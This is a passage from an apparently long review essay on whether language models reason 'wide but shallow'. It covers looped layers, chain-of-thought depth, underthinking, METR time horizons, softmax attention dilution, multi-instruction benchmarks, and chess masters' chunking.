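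The main alternative explanation is that Astra is simply a better model. Raschka attributes most of its success to better training methods and data, and OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" is not an explanation, because some specific mechanism must allow the additional steps. Better training could have produced such a mechanism, since small models trained on multi-step problems used more of their layers. The no-CoT horizon had also been growing for years before anyone reported a looped frontier model.

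OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. That statement does not cover the ability to work without a chain of thought, though OpenAI found that the two abilities are correlated. Together, the statement and the correlation are weak evidence against looping as the source of the second ability, because two abilities can grow together for different reasons.

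Contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data, is the least likely explanation for the whole jump. The UK AI Security Institute warned that it may have inflated the 30.9-minute figure. Subramani had also suspected it, but dropped the idea when Astra did well on new questions. The Redwood-led project had also not released its datasets publicly, although many of the underlying benchmarks are public. Contamination could still account for part of the math result, so the new questions are better evidence of longer chains than the 30.9-minute figure is.

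Looping and better training could both have contributed, and outsiders can't separate their effects by testing Astra alone. A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, one with looped layers and one with the same number of distinct layers, and compare them on new multi-hop questions. If the looped model did much better on chains of remembered facts but not on lookups in the prompt, the likely reason would be that looping gives the model a second chance to retrieve stored facts.

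Small networks show how much a model can work out by repeating the same computation. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples to solve very hard Sudokus without writing any steps. It ran the same layers repeatedly, gradually removing rule violations from its draft solution. Later versions with 7 million parameters did about as well. Each of these networks can only solve one kind of puzzle, and Ge and Liao consider it an open question whether the method will work for language, where there is often no single correct answer to converge on. Astra, a vastly larger model, solved 31% of the Sudokus in the Redwood-led suite without writing. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the scores aren't comparable, but greater size evidently doesn't make up for a lack of repetition on this kind of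 problem.

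## Does written reasoning supply the missing depth?

Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can make about four or five hops through remembered facts. Writing removes this fixed limit, because each token starts a new pass from the bottom layer, and that pass can build on the text so far. A model with 62 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can go through up to 620,000 layers in sequence, and it can write more if the problem requires it.

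For example, a model that writes doesn't need a shortcut to track the 300 switches that change at every tick. It writes down all 300 positions, uses them to work out the next 300, and repeats. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that their result implies a transformer can run any polynomial-time algorithm if it can write a polynomial number of tokens. This includes algorithms for the planning problems that seem to allow no parallel shortcut, although the proof only shows that suitable weights exist.

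### What a written step costs

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while one cell of Gemma 3 27B holds about 86,000 bits, at 16 bits per number. The positions of 300 switches take 300 bits, so the model needs at least 18 tokens per tick, or 300 if it writes a separate "on" or "off" for each switch. For 1,000 ticks, it needs between 18,000 and 300,000 tokens.

Passing an intermediate result back to the lower layers as text loses little when the result is a name or a number, but it loses more when the result is something like an impression of a chess position, which is hard to put into a few words.

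Long chains also require much more computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

Errors can accumulate as well. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and every step has to be right, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. But a model can also reread what it wrote, and if it finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the same chain succeeds about 90% of the time. So the reliability of a long chain depends at least as much on how well the model checks its work as on how rarely it makes mistakes.

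### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can have a model use a fixed number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on many short ones. The short chains can run at the same time, and a program then takes a majority vote or picks the best answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues asked when many short chains can replace one long chain.

Their task is like finding a route from a jumbled list of road segments. The list describes two separate road networks that are identical except for the junction names. The model gets a starting point and two destinations, one in each network, and has to decide which destination is reachable from the starting point.

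In the simplest version, each network is a single road of L segments. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step of written reasoning can look up the neighbors of one junction. Then L − 1 lookups are always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the answer is right exactly half the time. For a road of 100 segments, 99 lookups are enough, while 49 are no better than guessing. Taking a majority vote over many attempts doesn't help in the second case, because the majority of random guesses is also right only half the time.

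A more realistic version has forks. Each stage connects one junction to the next by a route of three segments and another of five, and also has a dead end. A model that can't see ahead has to guess. At the first junction it has three ways to go, and at each later one it has four, including the way back along the route it didn't take. The chance of finding the shortest route through d stages is therefore 1/(3 · 4^(d−1)), which falls quickly:

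| Stages | Chance that one short chain succeeds | Short chains needed for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 110 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | about 1,770 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | about 1.8 million |

Small four-layer transformers behaved much like this. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some to write only the shortest route and others to write a whole search, including the wrong turns. When the task had five stages, the first group produced a valid route 0% of the time and the second 100%. Three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters also did little better than chance on a similar task until they could write roughly a thousand tokens. They used many of those tokens to describe their general approach.

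According to the study's title, a long chain "can be worth exponentially many short ones". Part of the evidence is a theorem about chains whose length doesn't grow with the problem. It shows that a majority vote over polynomially many such chains does no better than guessing on large networks. The theorem assumes that a fixed number of parallel steps can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory (technically, that TC⁰ does not contain L). Taking a vote is itself a shallow computation, so combining many shallow chains this way still gives a shallow computation.

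The exponential result is a separate theorem about networks with forks, and it assumes that the model looks up one junction per written step. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has no direct theoretical backing. Sanford and colleagues' doubling trick suggests that a deeper transformer could follow several segments per token and so need a shorter chain. But a fixed number of layers can add only a fixed number of segments per token, so the problem would return on a long enough road.

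Similarly, thirty lawyers who each spend five minutes on the 200-page supply contract can do worse than one lawyer who spends two and a half hours on it. If nobody can get from clause 12 to the amendment at the back in five minutes, all thirty will guess. Parallel attempts work well when each is long enough to have a fair chance of success and someone can recognize the right answer. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, too, running more chains helped only once each chain was fairly long. Even then, for the same total number of tokens, their small transformers did better with longer chains than with more chains.

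They also took a model that had learned to write only direct routes through three stages, let it try many problems, and trained it further on its own valid answers. Some of those answers contained backtracking that was not in the original training data. After four rounds, the share of valid routes had risen from 21% to 92%, and its chains of reasoning had become longer.

### Dropping good ideas too early

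A model with room for a long chain of reasoning may still fill it with many short attempts, abandoning promising ideas before finding out where they lead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. The contract memo that lists thirty risks and develops none of them has a similar fault.

One study tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult math and science questions. Another model divided each answer into "thoughts", using phrases such as "alternatively" as clues. On a set of competition math problems, wrong answers were on average 225% longer than right ones, and the models switched thoughts 418% more often in them. In one example, QwQ went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens, although the first, which ended at token 411, could have led to the solution.

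Wang and colleagues measure the waste with an underthinking score, averaged over all wrong answers:

score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

In the example, this is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. An answer with no correct thought scores zero, because there was no good idea to abandon. On the 2024 AIME math exam, QwQ scored 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, scored 0.37. But on the hardest problems of another math test, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, 0.65 to QwQ's 0.58.

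These scores are probably too high. Two other models judged whether each thought was correct, and they were given the right answer. In a check on 90 examples, this procedure wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad thoughts. If such mistakes are independent, an answer with ten bad thoughts has an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept. The finding that over 70% of wrong answers contained a correct thought could therefore come largely from these mistakes. The correlation with switching is also ambiguous, since a model that can't solve a problem will try more approaches.

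Better evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who cut the models' odds of producing words like "alternatively" to about a twentieth during the first 600 tokens of each thought. Without further training, QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and asking it in the prompt to finish every idea did not help. So premature switching did cause some of the failures, but far fewer than the scores suggest.

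*SmartSwitch* (2025) similarly finds that models underthink more on harder problems. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) still treats underthinking as an unsolved problem and proposes training models to stay with promising thoughts. Neither paper gives evidence that the leading models of late 2026 switch thoughts as often as QwQ did. Outsiders can count the switches only when they can read the full chain of thought, which developers of closed models usually don't show.

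### Wandering instead of searching

Some models also explore carelessly, a different problem from giving up early. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if every step is legal, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps. They argue that the reasoning models of early 2025 did not search systematically. In one test, the models had to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

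Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters more on harder problems. Suppose a solution lies at the end of d yes-or-no choices, and at each choice the searcher remembers to consider both branches with probability q. If there are m solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the searcher succeeds almost always at a depth of 10, 57% of the time at a depth of 50, and 6% of the time at a depth of 100. A benchmark that stopped at a depth of 10 would miss this weakness.

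The formula compares the wanderer with a searcher who forgets nothing and has unlimited time. At a depth of 50 there are 2^50 possible endings, about a quadrillion, so neither a person nor a model could search them all. Human experts also skip most branches, but they do well because they choose the right ones to skip, which the formula doesn't account for.

Lu and colleagues asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the set grew, and the smaller models declined faster. The researchers didn't test people, but most people would also lose their place in a list of several thousand orderings. A model with tools could write a short program to do the task.

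### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that written reasoning fails comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that grow harder in a controlled way. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed completely. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had tokens left.

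Alex Lawsen replied within days that part of this collapse came from the test's design. A tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, a full list would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models wrote one that worked. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, because six or more pairs can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Apple's test counted every answer to these versions as a failure.

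The reply doesn't explain all the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which fit within the limit, but models already struggled at that size. Accumulating errors may explain this, since a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete only 36% of such lists. But Claude also failed at a river puzzle that takes just 11 moves, and neither length nor impossibility explains that failure. These models date from early 2025, and their results on the puzzles are weak evidence of what their successors can do with long chains.

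### Tasks that take people a day

Much stronger evidence of sustained work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers measured length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

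The exact number of hours is uncertain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the older tasks had become too easy for a precise estimate. The new tasks address that problem, but human times still vary a lot from person to person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as this variation would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

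The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

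Even at the low end of the range, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't follow one line of work for long. Suppose an agent has to make a slow program ten times faster. It measures where the time goes, changes one part, finds that the change broke something else, fixes that, and measures again. Each action depends on the result of the last, and a task that takes a person a day may require hundreds of them. If the record of the work outgrows what the model can read at once, the agent can save its plan and findings in a file and return to them later. Tools also add depth, because one command can start a program that performs a billion operations in sequence.

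A single pass is still limited, but for work like this that limit no longer determines what the whole system can accomplish. The system might be better described as a chain of many short, wide steps, connected by text and files.

### Why checkable answers matter

METR uses tests to judge whether an agent succeeded, but tests also help the agent as it works. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it learned of its mistakes only at the end, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. If a test reveals each mistake immediately and the agent can try again, it will almost always finish, because it no longer has to get every step right on the first try. Human programmers depend on tests in the same way, so the comparison with them is fair, but it is less informative about work where nothing reveals a mistake for weeks.

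Checkable answers also make training easier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and math, where a program can check the result, but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. The article also describes two METR tasks that require more judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The failures on METR's two tasks don't necessarily come from too little depth, since a model could reason at length and still have poor judgment about what makes an evaluation useful.

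Figures from inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

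The gap looks larger in Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which requires 80% success. By that standard, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The stricter standard is reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on the work, but it is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong, a perfect agent would succeed 85% of the time, and a few failures on short tasks would reduce its 80% horizon to minutes. Naam responds to this objection, among others. Real requests are also often vague, and an agent that has enough depth for a task can still fail because it misunderstands what the researcher wanted.

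Researchers could isolate sustained depth by giving agents long tasks with clear final answers, and comparing how well they do when they can run tests throughout with how well they do when they can't test anything before the end. If agents did about as well without the tests, they would be keeping long chains of reasoning correct by themselves. Writing long mathematical proofs without a proof checker comes fairly close to the condition without tests.

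## Does attention thin out when a task makes many demands?

When a model writes a memo that lists thirty risks and develops none, one proposed explanation is that a transformer has a limited supply of attention, so each extra clause, instruction or question leaves less for the others. This explanation draws on a real property of the architecture, but the property belongs to a single operation inside the network, and it is much harder to show that it limits the finished work.

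### How softmax dilutes attention

Softmax is the function that turns an attention head's scores s(i) into weights:

a(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j), summed over all positions j

Because the weights of one head add up to 1, every distractor reduces the weight on the relevant item. If that item scores 5 points more than each of n distractors, its weight is e^5 / (e^5 + n). Since e^5 is about 148, the item gets 60% of the weight among 100 distractors but only 1.5% among 10,000.

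To hold the weight at some level w, the gap between the scores has to grow with the logarithm of n:

gap = ln n + ln( w / (1 − w) )

| Distractors | Weight with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.60 | Signal compared with noise, with a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 | 0.15 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution is inevitable if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits, because every weight then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. The researchers trained a small attention head on sets of up to 16 items, and its weights became more even when they gave it larger sets.

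But the theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and the required gap grows very slowly with n. A gap of about 14 is enough for a million distractors, and the theorem does not rule out a trained head producing a gap that large.

A relevant item can also stand out with only a small weight, because the head's output is a weighted average in which the contributions of unrelated distractors partly cancel out. The last column of the table compares the relevant item's contribution with the typical size of the distractors' combined contribution, assuming that their values are random and independent. This ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Among 1,000 distractors, the item still stands out clearly with only 13% of the weight. Distractors that resemble each other, such as dozens of clauses about liability, would cancel out less.

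The limit on one head's attention doesn't apply to the whole model either. A model with 60 layers and 32 heads in each layer computes 1,920 separate sets of attention weights, and it computes new ones for each token. When it writes about the deadline for complaints, the same head doesn't need to attend to the other 29 risks at the same time.

An attention weight measures only how much one head reads from one position, and a model can read from the right position and still give the wrong answer. Attention in the psychological sense is different, because it concerns what a person selects to act on.

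### Finding an item and using it

That is what usually happened when models missed a match in an experiment from *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026). Gong tested 15 open models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task, a psychological test of working memory. The model reads a series of 24 letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance, such as three places back instead of two.

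As N increased from 1 to 4, the models' median sensitivity fell from 2.57 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance. Every series had 24 letters, so the decline can't be due to more letters competing for attention. When a model missed a true match, the heads that mattered most for the task attended elsewhere only 7% to 16% of the time, so attention to a neighboring letter by mistake probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

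When a model mistook a lure for a match, by contrast, those heads had usually attended to the lure, but the network's internal state still contained the information that the letter was in the wrong place. At N = 2, a simple classifier using this state correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches.

Gong then made the top three heads concentrate more sharply, which raised sensitivity by only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of each distractor letter, while leaving its position intact, raised sensitivity by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model's sensitivity at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38. When Gong adjusted all heads at once, slightly flatter attention was best in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in only two.

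These results favor interference over dilution, because the models mostly find the right letter but the content of other letters disturbs the decision. Small transformers with a single attention layer also did worse as N grew, and adding a second layer removed the decline. With two layers, the first can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. The prompts were short, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens over 100,000 tokens.

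### The color-word study

In June 2026, *PNAS Nexus* published a study in which language models' accuracy collapsed on long lists of color words. The work is older than the headlines suggested, since Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had released it as a preprint, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, in March 2025. Their main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes a test of models on the Stroop task, in which the word "blue" might appear in red ink and the right answer is "red". Each model received an image with between 1 and 40 words. GPT-4o named the ink color of mismatched words correctly 91% of the time in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude stayed accurate through 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour, according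 to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

The comparison conditions make simple dilution of attention an unlikely explanation. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, quotes Patel as saying that accuracy was nearly perfect when the models named the color of strings of X's. The models could evidently see the colors, and a list of X's divides attention among items just as a list of words does.

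On mixed lists, in which some words matched their ink, accuracy on the mismatched words fell even further, to nearly zero. (Dolan's lower figures of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude appear to come from these lists.) The models seem more likely to have drifted from naming colors into reading words than to have run out of capacity for resolving conflicts, since a mixed list contains fewer conflicts. When a word matches its ink, both tasks give the same answer. The answers so far then look increasingly like a list of words read aloud, and a language model tends to continue such patterns.

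Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, a mechanism that lets a goal suppress a habitual response from the outset. Patel adds that more training data could probably teach models to handle longer lists, but considers this a task-specific fix. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only slight improvements in smaller tests in September 2025. GPT-5 made no mistakes when it could write and run code, though using code avoids the conflict between goal and habit instead of resolving it.

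Other tests cast doubt on the broad conclusion. In a text version of the task, *CogBattery* (2026) found that models answered with the written word on 37.6% of mismatched trials, compared with 4.2% for people. But for models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. On a test of withholding a response, the nine models of that size made no false alarms, while people responded wrongly 21.4% of the time. However, people take that test under time pressure, which a text version removes.

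Part of the color-word problem may also arise during image processing, before the language model receives any input. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on more than 23,000 images of color words. CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink color only 15.9% of the time, not much better than guessing among ten colors. If the image-processing part of a chatbot has a similar bias, the language model receives a stronger signal for the word than for the ink color. GPT-4o did well on lists of five, so this bias can't be the whole explanation for its errors.

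### 5,000 keywords or seven constraints

Tests with many simultaneous instructions come closer to the demands of a contract review. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When asked to include all 500, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them.

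That result was out of date within a year. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes a repeat of the test in May 2026. Three of the original models did about as badly as before, but newer ones reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize had to make the lists much longer:

- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
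- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that, it sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and lost nearly half at 2,000.

If an attention head divided its weight evenly among 5,000 keywords, each would get 0.02%. GPT-5.5's success doesn't require spreading attention that thinly, because a model can work through the list and place a few words at a time. The test therefore shows that a model can keep track of a long list, but not that it can consider 5,000 things together.

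Models do far worse when every demand applies to the whole text. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models for short texts that met between 1 and 12 constraints, such as having exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter, or using only words of up to eight letters. A program checked the results. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. Since GPT-5.5 handled 5,000 demands of another kind, the number of demands is a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know their kind.

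Some of this collapse is the arithmetic of the ten-step job again: success rates of 90% on each of seven independent constraints multiply to 48%. But the success rate on individual constraints also fell. Averaged over all models, it followed

success rate per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. That means a drop from 72% for one constraint to about 41% for eight. In Claude 4.7 Opus, each extra constraint reduced the rate by only about 2% of its value.

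A shared budget could produce this decline, but it should also leave another trace. If effort spent on one constraint came at the expense of another, success on one should often go with failure on the other. Vasileva found almost no such trade-offs. Among 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation was slightly positive, and the only negative one that stood out was weak. (Differences between prompts could hide a trade-off, because an easy topic helps with every constraint.)

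The task itself also becomes harder as constraints accumulate, because fewer texts satisfy them all. At 12 constraints, Vasileva had to discard about 98% of randomly chosen combinations because they were impossible to satisfy. A person would also find it hard to write an essay under the remaining combinations, but the study has no human comparison. Neither Arize's test nor Vasileva's includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

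### Several problems in one prompt

Another way to add demands is to ask several unrelated questions at once. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this with 34 models in *REST*, rotating the questions so that each appeared in every position. With 3 to 12 grade-school math problems in a prompt, DeepSeek-R1 got 96.2% right, the same as when it answered them one at a time. On problems from the 2024 AIME exam, its accuracy fell from 81.7% when it answered them one at a time to 52.5% when a prompt contained two to five.

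DeepSeek-R1 did no measurably worse when given twelve easy problems at once, even though they make a longer prompt than two hard ones and divide attention among more questions. Hard problems in the same prompt seem to share the model's written reasoning. Pan and colleagues identify "overthinking", in which a model writes far more than a problem needs, as a major cause of the drop. Training models to reason briefly helped considerably. Two small models averaged 57% and 58% on single questions from five math tests, but with several questions per prompt, the ordinary model fell to 28% and the one trained for brevity fell only to 46%. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference, so the models weren't simply running out of space. The problem looks more like a poor habit of dividing up the work than a fixed limit.

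*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on prompts that combined a formatting instruction with a second task. Compliance with the format dropped by 2–21%, but emphasizing the instruction and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt brought it back to 90–100%. A reminder doesn't add capacity, so if the second task had used up a fixed budget, the reminder should not have restored so much compliance, at least not without harming the second task. However, the reminder became unreliable when there were several formatting instructions at once.

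### Length and number of demands

Longer lists of demands usually make prompts longer, so in many tests a drop in performance could come from either the number of demands or the amount of text. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments that come closer to separating the two.

One of them, NoLiMa, varies the length of the text and makes only one demand, finding a single fact in it. The question and the fact share no important words, so the model has to connect them by meaning. Of 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens, 11 were less than half as accurate at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the other two, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. But in RULER, an older test, nearly all of the 17 models could find a single fact when a simple search was enough.

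Dilution predicts this pattern. Words shared with the question should give the relevant passage a much higher score than its competitors, which is enough even in a long text. A connection in meaning probably gives it a smaller lead, which thousands of other tokens can outweigh. NoLiMa is therefore some of the best behavioral evidence for dilution, although it didn't measure attention weights in the closed models. Models may also have had little practice with questions that share few words with the relevant passage in a long text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and given the progress on IFScale, the newest models may not have the same weakness.

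The opposite experiment keeps the length fixed and varies the number of things to track. Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to named values and asked for the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two values, but its accuracy fell below 5% with 46. The number of values therefore matters apart from length. Dilution can't easily explain the drop, because the number of tokens stayed the same, but outdated values compete with the current one, as the lures do in the N-back task. Across models, a larger size predicted better results, but a longer maximum input did not.

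Kutomanov's own experiment makes the demands as uniform as possible. Each rule is to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so all rules are equally hard and none can conflict. Kutomanov uses a statistical model to estimate the effects of text length, number of rules and other factors separately. From 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, Kutomanov estimates that it could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the figure dropped to 18 or 19. Having more rules and having to apply them more often thus each reduced accuracy.

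People have trouble holding more than about four unrelated items in mind, though they can consult a written list as often as they like. On one list-learning test, the models in CogBattery recalled 13.5 of 16 words after the first presentation, while people recalled 7.2. The models still had the list in their input, and access to the whole input is the kind of width their architecture provides.

### Are models too narrow instead?

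Some critics of the wide-but-shallow account argue that it gets the problem backward and that models are not nearly wide enough. On this view, a model fails to notice what matters because its picture of the situation is poor, and more steps of reasoning from that picture would not help much. A model reviewing the supply contract might represent the liability cap as a standard clause, without the connection to insurance that would make a specialist stop and check.

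With a full input of 128,000 tokens, Gemma 3 27B stores about 688 million numbers in each layer. But it chooses the next token from the final list of 5,376 numbers at a single position, and its attention heads have to fit everything relevant into that list. A model could therefore be very wide in what it stores but rather narrow where it makes a decision. Gemini 3 Pro also did better when 300 meaningless numbers followed a question, which suggests that models can use more room for parallel processing than a short prompt gives them.

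Gong's results support part of this view, because the content of different items interfered when the model had to decide. They also count against the simplest remedy, which is to use longer lists of numbers at each position. Larger models usually have longer lists, so if crowding caused the interference, they should have gained less from the removal of distractors, but they gained more. This isn't a clean test, because the largest model had only 14 billion parameters and the models differed in depth as well as width. Researchers could run a clean test by training models of equal depth but different width and comparing how often they overlook relevant facts in the prompt.

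A model can be both too narrow and too shallow. But if the critics are right, longer written reasoning should help less than a better initial reading of the problem.

### How to detect a shared budget

If accuracy falls as a task makes more demands, that doesn't by itself show that the demands share a fixed capacity. Interference between similar demands would also lower accuracy. Even if errors were independent, each added demand would lower the chance of getting everything right.

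A better experiment could use Kutomanov's replacement rules. Every prompt would contain the same 40 rules and the same number of words to process, and a line at the top would state which rules are in force. One rule, A, would always be in force and would apply 20 times in every text. Researchers would then increase the number of other active rules while keeping the total number of replacements the same.

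| | Fixed shared budget | Interference | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A as more rules apply | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Accuracy on the other rules when the prompt gives A priority | Falls | Need not change | Stays the same |
| Accuracy on all rules when their words are less alike | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |

The second row is the most important. If the budget is fixed, any gain for A must come from the other rules. Researchers could vary the priority of A in small steps and plot accuracy on A against accuracy on the other rules. If accuracy on the others fell steadily as accuracy on A rose, at the same rate across different kinds of rules, that would be strong evidence of a common budget. A reminder that improved accuracy on A without reducing it on the others would be evidence against one.

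Even a clear trade-off would not show that softmax causes it, since the rules might instead compete for space in the final list of numbers or for written reasoning. To test softmax directly, researchers would need an open model and prompts of very different lengths. They would increase the weight that the relevant heads give to rule A at the moment it applies. If dilution is the cause, this should restore accuracy in long prompts and have little effect in short ones. Gong's version of the intervention had little effect, but it was tested only on short prompts.

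## How does a human expert think differently?

"Wide but shallow" compares models with people, so it could just as easily be wrong about people. Experts are usually thought to hold only a few things in mind but to think each of them through. Psychologists have good evidence that experts can hold only a few things in mind, but it is less certain that they think each one through, because much of their advantage comes from recognizing things at a glance.

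### What a chess master sees

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) compared a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

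Chase and Simon argue that a master, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but that each of the master's items is a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces. The player holds only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. Building a large enough stock of chunks takes years of practice. A common estimate for a master is 50,000, though some psychologists consider that too high.

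Later research changed the details. In one study, players usually recalled no more than three chunks, but some of the masters' chunks contained as many as 15 pieces. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined results from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage on random material. This still fits the theory, because a few small, familiar groups turn up even on a scrambled board. With only one master, Chase and Simon could easily have missed this advantage.

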